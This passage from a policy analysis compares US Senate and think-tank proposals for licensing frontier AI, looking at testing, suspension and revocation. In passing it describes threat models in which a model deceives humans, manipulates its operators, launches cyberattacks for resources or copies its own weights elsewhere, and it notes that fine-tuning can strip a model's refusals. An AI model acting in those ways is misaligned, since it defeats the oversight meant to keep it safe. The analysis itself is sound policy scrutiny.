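Another Senate bill did spell out how to revoke a license, though it mainly targeted large online platforms. On July 27, 2023, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, who had raised revocation with Altman in May, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. It would create a commission with an office to license "dominant platforms," which the bill defines partly by monthly users and annual sales.

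*Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023) says the bill probably covers the biggest chatbots, because its definition of a platform includes services that answer users' queries by displaying large amounts of information. A startup with a dangerous model and few customers would not need a license. Lenhart, a former congressional technology adviser, notes that many supporters of licensing would rather define coverage by risk, and that critics fear this would keep new companies out of the market.

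Under the text before the U.S. Senate, no one would examine a dominant platform's products before granting it a license. The office "shall grant a license to each operator" of such a platform, unless a national security review of a foreign applicant finds a threat, and the license would serve mainly as something the government could revoke.

To revoke it, the office would petition the commission, which would consider whether the company had engaged in "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that caused "significant harm," and had failed to address the causes. Each element narrows the power:

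- "Repeated" excludes a single violation, however serious.
- "Egregious" excludes minor violations, even many of them. The bill does not define the word, so the commission would have to decide where the line falls.
- "Illegal" means that the company must have broken a law, a rule or an order. A lawful product that turns out to be dangerous does not count.
- The harm must already have happened, and must have fallen on the platform's users, the company's employees, shareholders or business partners, or communities where it does business. A risk of future harm is not enough.
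- The company can save its license by dealing with the causes, for instance by firing the executive who oversaw the misconduct.

The commission "shall consider" these factors, but the bill does not expressly forbid revocation when one is missing. A company would certainly argue in court that all of them are required. The drafting is also rough in making the misconduct factor "subject to paragraph (4)," because the subsection has only three paragraphs.

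Revoking a license would be slow. The company would have 180 days to respond to the petition, and the commission would have another 180 days to rule. If the commission granted the petition, the company could go to court, and the office would revoke the license one year after the ruling or after the commission determined that the court would not overturn it, whichever came later. If the company and the commission both used all their time, the company would keep operating for almost two years, plus any time the lawsuit added. The bill does not provide for suspending the license in the meantime, although state attorneys general and private parties could ask a court for a temporary injunction against some violations.

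The delay makes sense given the penalty. A company that lost its license would no longer count as a corporation under federal law and "may not operate in the United States." Because this would destroy a large business, the commission would have good reason never to do it. In the test case, a developer lawfully releases a model in January and outsiders get past its safeguards in June. The commission could hardly begin revoking the license, because the developer has broken no law and nobody has yet shown repeated misconduct or actual harm.

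### The 2025 bill, clause by clause

On September 29, 2025, Hawley introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The bill dropped the independent oversight body proposed in their framework and would put the Secretary of Energy, a member of the president's cabinet, in charge of its program.

Section 3 applies the bill to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which amounts to passing a new law. The Center for AI Policy had instead wanted the regulator to move the threshold as algorithms improved.

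A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run also counts, so the duties begin before the model exists. To "deploy" a system means to give anyone access to it "outside the custody of the developer," which includes publishing the model as open source. A company that only uses its own model internally has not deployed it.

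Section 4(a) requires each developer to take part in the testing program and to hand over, on request, whatever the secretary needs to carry it out. That may include the code, the training data and the model's weights. The weights are among the most valuable secrets of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and the bill contains no rules for how the department must protect them.

Section 4(b) prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with section 4(a). The bill does not exempt models released before its enactment, so the ban would probably also apply to companies that keep selling access to older models.

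Violators "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day," or at least $365 million for a full year. The bill sets no maximum and does not specify who imposes the fine or whether the company gets a hearing first.

Under section 5, the secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program, which would offer classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." The term covers use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, attempts by the system to deceive humans or escape their control, and significant erosion of competition and healthy labor markets. Testers would have to try to get past safeguards using methods at least as strong as those the department expected to see in the real world. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks identified in testing.

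*Review* (2025), a post on the security policy blog Chemical Facility Security News, points out that the bill provides no new money for this. The department would have to pay for classified facilities and expert testers from its existing budget.

Within 360 days of enactment, and perhaps only nine months after testing began, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, then update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The two senators had proposed a license themselves in 2023, but under the bill the secretary would recommend licensing requirements and a later Congress would have to enact them. The program would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization."

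The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The sunset clause does not mention the ban in section 4, but the ban would have nothing to enforce once there was no program to join.

### Whether compliance amounts to permission

The bill sets no safety criteria and does not require government clearance, so a model cannot fail the tests. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model the day after the department's report described it as extremely dangerous. News coverage nevertheless described the bill as a system of government approval. *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, in Nextgov, reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's safety criteria, and would pay the daily fine for operating without "government clearance."

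The bill does not define "participate." The word might mean only that a developer enrolls and supplies what the secretary requests, or it might also mean that the developer has to wait until testing is finished. MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, takes the bill to require submission for testing before deployment. If the secretary could also make developers wait for the tests to finish, officials could delay a release by testing slowly, and the program would start to work like a license. The bill does not expressly give the secretary that power, and a developer facing a long delay could reasonably argue that it was already participating.

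On the plainest reading, joining the program lifts a ban without creating a permission that officials can withdraw. The Administrative Procedure Act defines a license broadly enough that a letter from the department confirming compliance might count as one, but the bill does not require such a letter. Without it, the secretary has nothing to suspend, and the developer has no clear claim to the written warning that section 558(c) guarantees license holders.

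The ban can return, however. If the secretary requests a deployed model's weights and the developer refuses, the developer is out of compliance, its service becomes unlawful, and fines begin without a suspension order. This could be harsher than an ordinary suspension, because a developer that thought the request went beyond what the program needed would risk at least $1 million for each day it argued. It is also easier to escape, since the developer can end the ban by handing over the weights. The ban starts and ends this way regardless of how dangerous the model is.

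Chemical Facility Security News called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. That forecast is plausible, given the bill's penalties and the licensing recommendations it requires. But the bill as written would not let the Energy Department reject a frontier model, although it would give the department a great deal of information about such models.

The sponsors defend stopping there by arguing that Congress needs evidence before it regulates. Hawley said the testing would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks." The approach addresses Amodei's 2023 warning that a regulator without good measurements would be a rubber stamp, and it fits CSET's advice to define harm before licensing anyone. The drawback is that officials who found a serious danger during the seven years would have to ask the developer to act, use some other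 law, or wait for Congress.

### The test case under the 2025 bill

If the bill had been law when the developer in the test case released its model in January, the developer would already have joined the program and supplied the weights. The department's testers would have tried to get past the safeguards, and might have found the same weakness that outside researchers demonstrated in June. If so, the developer would have received a report that described the problem and recommended ways to reduce the risk, but it could have ignored the report.

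After the June demonstration, the department could test the model again, request more information, recommend containment measures and tell Congress that the model threatened critical infrastructure. It could not order the developer to take the model down, limit who could use it or repair the safeguards. As long as the developer kept cooperating, the model would stay online even if the department agreed with all the researchers' findings.

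If the developer had published the weights, the bill would apply to some of the people who downloaded them. A company that substantially modified the model and sold access to its own version would count as a covered developer, so it would have to join the program or face the daily fine. A license held only by the original developer would not cover that company. The bill still would not let the department stop the new version, and someone who ran a copy privately would not count as deploying it.

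### The bill in 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action. Bills remain pending throughout a two-year Congress, so Hawley and Blumenthal did not need to reintroduce theirs in 2026. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

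## The Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework and the bill that followed

Four senators besides Hawley and Blumenthal also proposed, on April 16, 2024, that developers get a federal license before releasing a frontier model. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. By December, when they turned the proposal into a bill, they had dropped the license. The bill would instead give a Commerce Department official about three months to object to a release.

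### Four risks and one threshold

The senators addressed their proposal to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In the cover letter, included in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) from King's office, they acknowledged that AI might also worsen fraud, bias and threats to elections. Their plan dealt only with biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried that a single tool would collect it for people with no expertise. They also cited testimony that the government might lack the authority to respond.

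AGORA's two-page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) covers models that meet two conditions. The developer must have trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the senators took from President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The model must also be either a capable general-purpose system or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

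Because a model has to meet both conditions, a small program built to design viruses would fall outside the framework, however dangerous it was. The senators wanted to regulate only the largest models, which they described as "still yet to be developed," so their agency might have had nothing to license at first, like the one Altman had described to Senator Hirono.

### From the chips to the release

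The framework's duties cover the stages from hardware to a model's release. Companies that sell or rent out large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and heavy use to an oversight body and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.

Developers would notify the oversight body before starting a training run but would not need permission to train. They would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model.

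Before deploying a model, a developer would have to "undergo evaluation and obtain a license," and the evaluation could consider only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Blumenthal and Hawley had based their license on a company's procedures, such as having a testing program. Under the Romney framework, a developer with excellent procedures could still be refused a license if its model had weak safeguards.

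The senators left open who would run the system and listed four options:

- a new interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security
- the Commerce Department, using its standards laboratory and its export control bureau
- the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with classified information
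- a new agency

The choice would affect how quickly anyone could suspend a license. A committee would bring in more expertise, but its members would have to agree before acting. A single department could probably move faster in an emergency.

Like the Blumenthal-Hawley outline, the framework does not mention suspending or revoking a license.

### Withdrawing a license, tier by tier

The senators proposed a "tiered licensing structure" that would determine how widely a developer could share a model. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or for limited public use. The effect of withdrawing a license would depend heavily on the tier.

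If a model were restricted to vetted customers, the developer would have a list of everyone with access. If it hosted the model, it could close those accounts in minutes. Some customers might have a copy on their own machines, so the license would need to make the developer require them to delete it. Few customers would be affected, but they might include a hospital or a power company that had come to depend on the model.

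Withdrawing a license for limited public use would affect far more people. The framework does not define the term, which could cover a public service with restricted features or a cap on users. The developer could shut the service down, but officials could instead move the model down a tier, so that anonymous users lost access while vetted customers kept it. An all-or-nothing license lacks this milder option, which would suit a dispute over how dangerous a model is because a mistaken decision would do less damage.

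Withdrawing an open-source license would come too late for copies already downloaded, as Amodei's 2023 testimony implied. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone with a copy can remove the safety mechanisms, connect the model to other tools and share the result without the developer's help or knowledge.

Taking the weights off the main download sites would not stop people who already have them from sharing them by other means, as NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, pointed out in 2024. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, which lets users pass files directly to one another, leaving no central server for a regulator to shut down.

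OpenAI has acknowledged the same limit on its own open models, warning in its *gpt-oss model card* that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past their refusals and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access. By August 2026 one of those models, gpt-oss-120b, had more than 3 million downloads a month from a single site, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). By contrast, the federal restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 could take effect because Anthropic hosted the models itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* counts those restrictions as part of a "de facto" licensing scheme.

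Revoking the license for an open-source model would still require the developer to stop distributing the model and selling access to it, and law-abiding companies would probably stop building on it. But an attacker who already had a copy could keep using it.

### What "low risk" would have to mean

Reserving open-source licenses for low-risk models is a sensible response to this problem, provided that evaluators measure what a model can do with its refusals removed. A model may be low-risk because it is unable to help build a weapon, or because it is able to but refuses. In the second case, anyone can remove the refusals once the weights are published.

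Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, told Romney's office in *Re* (2024) that more fine-tuning can quickly and cheaply undo this training. MIRI recommended treating any model meant for publication as if it had no safety training.

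The framework's evaluation, which covers only whether a model has sufficient safeguards, therefore works much better for a hosted service than for published weights. Before granting an open-source license, the oversight body would need to test the model with its safeguards removed and account for improvements users might make later, because it could not undo the release. Regulators had little to guide them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly.

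IBM thought openness made models safer. Chris Padilla, its vice president for government affairs, argued that a large community of developers can find dangers better than one company examining its own product, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Instead of a license, IBM wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm.

Padilla's argument is good on finding flaws but weaker on fixing them. If outsiders discover that an open model helps attackers, the developer can publish a safer version. Responsible users will switch to it, but attackers will keep the old one. Refusing to license open-source models would also stop researchers from auditing models independently, and people who need a private copy or a version in a neglected language would have to rely on a few large companies.

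### MIRI's objection about loss of control

MIRI called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it covered only what people might do with a model. It wanted the senators to add the danger that a very capable model would act harmfully on its own, even when its users meant well. Its examples were a model launching a cyberattack to get more resources, manipulating its operators, or copying its own weights to a less secure location.

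This objection also concerns when a license should apply. Requiring a license for deployment makes sense if the danger comes from malicious users, because outsiders cannot misuse a model they do not have. But if the danger comes from the model itself, it may arise during training or while the developer's staff use the model internally. A deployment license would not cover either case, so MIRI asked for tests during development as well as before deployment.

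MIRI admitted that such tests would be very hard. To test for misuse, experts can pick the most dangerous tasks and see whether a person can complete them with the model's help. To test for what MIRI called model autonomy, evaluators would have to discover everything a model can do, and nobody knew how to tell whether they had succeeded. MIRI took this as a reason to start the research early. It also means an agency with the power to suspend a license over loss of control would have had trouble proving its case, at least in 2024.

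MIRI also wanted the licensing system to include outside audits, because laboratories should not be "grading their own homework." It wanted the regulator to be able to adjust the compute threshold quickly, since the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability was halving about every eight months.

### The bill's office and thresholds

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They chose the Commerce Department from their four options, and the bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there, run by a new under secretary confirmed by the Senate. The office would have had to coordinate with eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, each of which would have lent it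 at least one employee for a year or more. The bill would have authorized $50 million.

The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds radiological threats to the four original risks. It also drops the duty to notify the government before a training run. Developers would still have to follow the office's standards for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and report how they did so.

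A second threshold would apply to data centers. Anyone who owned one with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and networking fast enough to train frontier models, would have to report its location and owner. At that speed, a data center would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs take longer because no data center reaches its theoretical maximum. The office would learn from these reports where developers could train a frontier model, but not when they were training one.

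Only Congress, not the under secretary, could change the model threshold. The secretary of commerce would recommend changes to Congress at least every two years. At the rate MIRI cited, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of eight in two years. A developer could then match the abilities of a model at the threshold with about 1.25 x 10^25 operations, without being covered by the law.

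Another flaw is that the definition of a covered model includes only models "accessible to users in the United States," but the office is supposed to review models before release, when no user has access to them. A court would probably read the phrase to include models that a developer plans to offer to Americans, since otherwise the office would have almost nothing to review. A developer that wanted to avoid review could still argue that its unreleased model is not covered.

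### What a developer would submit

Anyone seeking to deploy a covered model would have to test it, notify the under secretary in writing and submit the results. The office would design the test, but the developer would run it. The sponsors called it a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Testing by the developer falls well short of the outside audits MIRI wanted, though the under secretary could ask for any additional materials needed for a review.

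The test would compare the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without a covered frontier model. If someone could already make a poison with a search engine, a model that gave the same instructions would add little risk. The office would then use a standard scoring guide to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

The bill's baseline closely follows the framework's concern with human misuse. The under secretary could require the test to cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but no others. MacKenzie's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* nevertheless described the legislation as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The two overlap somewhat, since a test of hacking ability would also reveal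 a skill that a model could use on its own, but the office could not require a test of whether the model would do so.

### Ninety days to object

After receiving the notice, the under secretary could choose whether to start a review. Any review would have to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security from one of the listed threats, and would have to notify the developer within five days of finishing the review.

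A developer that received a prohibition would get an explanation and could ask for another review, which the office would have to prioritize and complete within 90 days. It could also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. A developer that used both in turn might wait about nine months from its first notice. The bill does not provide for an appeal to an independent judge, although the Administrative Procedure Act would probably let the developer sue after the secretary's decision.

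Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For other violations, the under secretary would impose a fine of up to $1 million a day. Hawley and Blumenthal later set $1 million a day as the minimum fine in their 2025 bill. The attorney general could also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief," which might include an order to stop.

The bill does not contain the word "license," and it drops the framework's requirement that a developer get government approval before releasing a model. Section 9 would instead bar a developer from releasing a model that the government had prohibited, so a release would be lawful if the office did nothing.

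The sponsors called this a "presumption of approval," a phrase that is also missing from the bill's text. The bill sets a 90-day deadline for the office to review a model but does not require the developer to wait, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported that developers would have to give the office that time. A company that had submitted its results could apparently release the model the next day and risk a prohibition later. Section 8 allows regulations on timing, so the secretary could probably require notice 90 days before release. That would create a waiting period and make the system much more like a license.

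The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. The under secretary could prohibit a deployment or let it proceed, but would have no express power to approve a model for vetted customers only. The bill treats publishing weights as a kind of deployment and sets no stricter standard for it. The office might reach a compromise informally by prohibiting a broad release and then accepting a narrower one on a second review.

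### Whether the office could reopen a decision

The office could not prohibit a model on the basis of evidence that emerged after the review period. It could prohibit a model only after a review, and a review could begin only when someone gave notice that they wanted to deploy a model or when a developer asked for a prohibition to be reconsidered. Once the 90 days and the five-day notice period had passed, the under secretary could not start a new review.

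A developer that released its model immediately after giving notice would risk a prohibition during the short review period. The bill defines deployment to include providing access, so a prohibition would probably require the developer to shut down a service already in use. After the review, the office could not prohibit the model's deployment unless the developer submitted a new version.

The sponsors compared their review to CFIUS, but CFIUS can examine some foreign investments after they close, and the president can order a buyer to sell. The senators adopted the review but not the power to undo a deal. This omission is surprising in a bill about weapons, because testers would have only a few months to find abilities that users might discover over years. It does give developers certainty, which would matter to a company deciding whether to build a product on a new model.

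Suppose the developer in the test case tested its model properly, the office accepted its notice on January 1, and the under secretary did not object. The power to prohibit the model would have expired in early April. The researchers who got past the safeguards published in June, so the office could only ask the developer to act. If they had published in March, the office could have used their findings in a review already underway.

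The attorney general could go to court if the developer had skipped the required red-teaming or submitted false results, but the developer in the test case broke no rule. It might even have a reason to avoid the most thorough repair, retraining the model to resist the attack. Someone who fine-tunes a covered model counts as its developer, so retraining might create a new model that needed its own test and notice. The office could then prohibit the repaired version while the flawed one remained lawful. The bill does not specify when an update counts as a new model, so a cautious company might prefer to add an outside filter and leave the model unchanged.

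If the developer had published the weights in January, even a prohibition within the first three months would have done little. Under the bill's definition, only a covered developer can "deploy" a model, so a website or an individual that passed on an unmodified copy would not violate the ban. A company that fine-tuned the model and offered its own version would probably have to test it and notify the office, which would give officials a new chance to object.

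### What became of the bill

The Center for AI Policy, which had drafted its own licensing bill, supported the senators' weaker one. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, praised the bill in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) for combining business-friendly terms, such as the presumption of approval and the 90-day deadline, with prison sentences and large fines. He said it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation." He was probably right about the small effect on innovation, since most developers would only have to run a test and send in the results. The security would depend on the office spotting a danger in its one review.

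Green-Lowe also expected the office to have a team of 50 technical experts. The bill would let the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, which would help it compete for AI specialists, but would not require it to hire that many.

Timing hurt the bill's chances more than opposition did. Romney told Roll Call in June 2024 that the proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses," especially before an election. He was retiring from the Senate, and the sponsors introduced the bill two weeks before the Congress ended. Romney called it a starting point for discussion with the next Congress and the incoming Trump administration.

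Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists only two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, both on December 19. The bill died on January 3, 2025, without a hearing or a vote.

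## Think-tank draft bills and licensing plans

The Center for AI Policy published its own, much stricter bill eight months before it praised the Romney group's. That bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require developers of the most dangerous models to get a separate permit for each of four activities, from assembling the chips to releasing the finished model. In an emergency, the government could suspend those permits.

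The Center for AI Policy wrote the bill as model legislation that members of Congress could introduce or borrow from. In the center's April 9 *Release* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with AI's dangers and that the government must be ready to "intervene rapidly" in an emergency.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024). He sympathized with the bill's purpose but found many faults in the drafting. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the bill in *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in Reason. The bill had no sponsor in Congress at the time.

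### The tiers of concern

The bill would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by an administrator nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, and they could not lobby for three years after leaving. Blumenthal and Hawley had promised strong conflict of interest rules but had not written any. Mowshowitz worried that the bill's restrictions might be too harsh. They would make recruiting harder, since many of the experts work at AI companies. The agency could offset some of this by hiring faster and paying many of its staff 150 percent of base pay.

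At first, a model whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations would be of low concern, and its developer would have no duties. That is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the Senate bills, and Mowshowitz thought it too low. Larger models would start as medium concern, meaning they had a small chance of acquiring a capability that could pose major security risks, such as speeding up the development of biological weapons. A high-concern model would already have at least one such capability, or would be at or very near the frontier of AI development. Only high-concern models would need permits.

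The center's proposal would require tests during training so that a capability threshold could apply before a model was finished. Before training a medium-concern model, the developer would register its plan, including the model's purpose, where the training would happen and the most computing power it would use. It would then test the model every month. If the model scored 80 percent on any of the specified benchmarks, it would become a high-concern model, and the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency.

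The registered plan would also have to include the model's final benchmark scores, which no developer can know before training. Mowshowitz found this odd. The drafters may have wanted a forecast, since a developer's "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities" would count in its favor when it applies for a permit.

A developer could avoid the permit system by making its model do badly on the tests. The bill makes intentionally sabotaging a benchmark score a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz wanted it to be a felony, like lying on an application. That seems right, because a false score could let the developer avoid applying at all.

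The draft bill left the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, for the agency to define within 12 months, so developers could not yet tell how close their systems were to it. The agency would have 30 months to write the requirements for deploying these systems. It would have to consider whether there was mathematical proof that a system was aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz expected almost every system in this tier to fail such tests, so the tier would amount to a ban until researchers found better methods.

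### Four permits

A high-concern model would need four kinds of permit. The table follows Mowshowitz's account.

| Permit | What it would cover | What reviewers would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with its features declared in advance | The most capable the model should become and why that is safe; plans to halt if training departs from predictions; protection against the model escaping |
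| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final version of one model, for a specific set of users | Evidence that the model is aligned; plans to monitor it and shut it down; risks such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication |

The weights permit goes beyond anything in the Senate proposals, because someone would need it merely to possess the weights of a high-concern model. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be a misdemeanor. Suspending the weights permit, unlike suspending only the deployment permit, would therefore stop the developer's staff from using the model internally.

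Each permit would apply to one model or one set of hardware, so losing it would not automatically shut down the rest of the company. The disadvantage is that developers would have to file many applications. They would need a new training permit to add undeclared features, and a new deployment permit if they substantially changed the model or its users. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini chatbot what counted as a feature, and it answered that even a button for clearing the chat history might. That answer has no legal weight, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the same question before every update.

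Tools with a narrow purpose, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. A weather forecaster with a high-concern model would still have to apply, but the burden would be light. Chilson therefore overstated his case when he wrote that the agency would govern systems "from weather forecasting to weapons," as did Green-Lowe, who replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts harmless systems like weather models.

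Mowshowitz objected to the list itself because it includes image generators and sorts systems by their use. He wanted the agency to assess what a model could do. The drafters may have had in mind companies that adapt an existing model for a small job, and he agreed that the agency should leave such companies alone.

The bill would also track high-performance AI chips. Chilson reported that anyone who bought, sold, gave away or transported even one covered chip without the required form would commit a crime. Mowshowitz wanted the bill to specify which chips it covered. Tracking chips would help officials enforce a suspension, since they would know where a developer might try to keep running its model. It would help less if developers learned to train frontier models on scattered, ordinary computers. Jules Robins, who read the bill at Mowshowitz's request, raised that possibility, but Mowshowitz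 expected the method to remain inefficient for some time.

### How judges would score an application

The administrator would appoint people to serve as "AI Judges." Three judges, chosen at random, would review each application with help from private technical evaluators. They would have 60 days to approve the application, approve it with conditions, reject it or ask for revisions, though the draft allows for the agency being too busy to meet the deadline.

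The panel would score the applicant's plans, including those for getting liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents. It would also score the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out the plans. The bill does not set a passing score. The agency would write the scoring rules and update them at least once a year.

Mowshowitz's main criticism was that a developer could spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would get it approved. He wanted more fixed requirements and less scoring by points. He thought scoring an applicant's reputation would let officials turn away newcomers or people they disliked, and gave Elon Musk as an example. Whether a company can do what it promises does matter, because a shutdown plan is useless if nobody at the company can carry it out. But the panel could judge that from the company's staff, equipment and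 past incidents, and also scoring reputation would add little except room for favoritism.

He also admitted that a developer determined to get around fixed rules would look for gaps, so the rules would have to be stricter for everyone.

A rejected developer could go to a permanent appeals board, which could consider the issues afresh, and then to court. Mowshowitz called this backwards, arguing that criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, whereas here the worse mistake would be approving a dangerous model. Robins noted that the agency's deputy administrator for public interest would have legal standing to challenge an administrator who was not cautious enough, which weakens the objection. But Robins also thought that confidentiality rules could hinder the deputy.

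The penalties could discourage developers that expect to be rejected from applying. Training a model after the agency had rejected it would be a felony, but using or improving one without ever applying would be only a misdemeanor. Mowshowitz disliked those incentives.

### Open models under the scoring rules

By Mowshowitz's count, a developer that published a model's weights would fail five of the eight tests for deployment. It could not trace users, keep the model out of certain countries, prevent risky modifications or shut the model down, and users could train away any alignment the model had. He concluded that the bill should simply prohibit publishing the weights of high-concern models.

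The drafters told the panels to make no automatic determinations and to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that a model might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market." This gives a panel little guidance, because it would reject nearly every open release if it followed the scoring rules, and would have to excuse failures that would disqualify any other applicant if it gave weight to openness.

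Chilson said open-source projects would have to verify every user's identity. Green-Lowe called that false, pointing out that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to treat them fairly, but neither point addresses identity checks. The score for a weights permit depends partly on knowing customers' identities, and the score for deployment depends partly on traceability. An open project might not strictly have to track its users, but it would lose points if it didn't.

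### Conditions, suspensions and emergency orders

The panel could attach conditions when granting a permit, such as outside audits, attempts to break into the developer's systems, limits on computing power, watermarks or mandatory insurance. The agency would have to explain why it had left out any precaution on the bill's list. The conditions would presumably last as long as the permit, and the developer could challenge them before the appeals board and then in court. Knowingly violating a condition would be a felony, which Mowshowitz said carried 10 to 25 years in prison. The violation would not in itself revoke the permit.

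It is much less clear whether the agency could suspend or revoke a permit in ordinary times. Mowshowitz mentions suspending permits only as an emergency power, though he skipped what he took to be standard boilerplate. Chilson writes that the agency could also halt a permit holder's research on a model that "proves too competent." This fits the scoring of training permits, which favors plans to stop a run when the model's abilities depart from predictions. That power would not obviously apply to a model already in use.

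If the bill contains nothing more, a developer that had complied with its deployment permit's conditions could lose the permit only in an emergency. The agency might argue that the power to grant a permit implies the power to suspend it, but section 558(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to have legal authority for a sanction. The center's bill directs courts to interpret it broadly, but it delegates power to reduce risks "using any and all of the methods described in this Act." If the bill describes no non-emergency suspension, a broad reading would not easily supply one. Any suspension a court did allow would be subject to the warning requirement in section 558(c).

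The emergency powers are far broader. According to Mowshowitz, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related national security risk, and only Congress could extend it. The government could then suspend permits, order companies to stop particular activities or take precautions, and limit access to hardware. *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile opinion piece in The Federalist, quotes other powers from the bill. The agency could "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights," keep named people away from AI systems or hardware, and impose a general moratorium on using or developing frontier AI.

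The administrator could also use emergency powers before the president acted. Chilson wrote that the administrator alone could shut down the whole frontier AI industry for six months, but Green-Lowe replied that the powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

Neither mentions a hearing before an order takes effect. A developer could probably sue the agency afterward, but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an emergency order and failing to take steps within one's power to comply would be a felony. The bill also lets the administrator take other actions he or she "deems necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk." The word "deems" would make such a decision hard to challenge, because a court might ask only whether the administrator's belief was reasonable.

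Mowshowitz disliked states of emergency but defended this one. He argued that if a president concluded that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe, waiting for Congress would be absurd. He thought a president would act anyway, and he preferred an open legal power to an improvised one. The argument is strong for a single system that is about to do great harm. It is weaker for a moratorium on everyone's models, and it doesn't justify requiring an emergency before officials can deal with one faulty product. If an agency cannot suspend a permit in the ordinary way, its officials will be tempted to call a lesser danger an emergency.

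Section 6 of the bill also appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to "the emergency powers granted by Section 11," but in Mowshowitz's walkthrough of the bill, section 11 covers appeals and the emergency powers are in section 16.

### Changing the rules after a release

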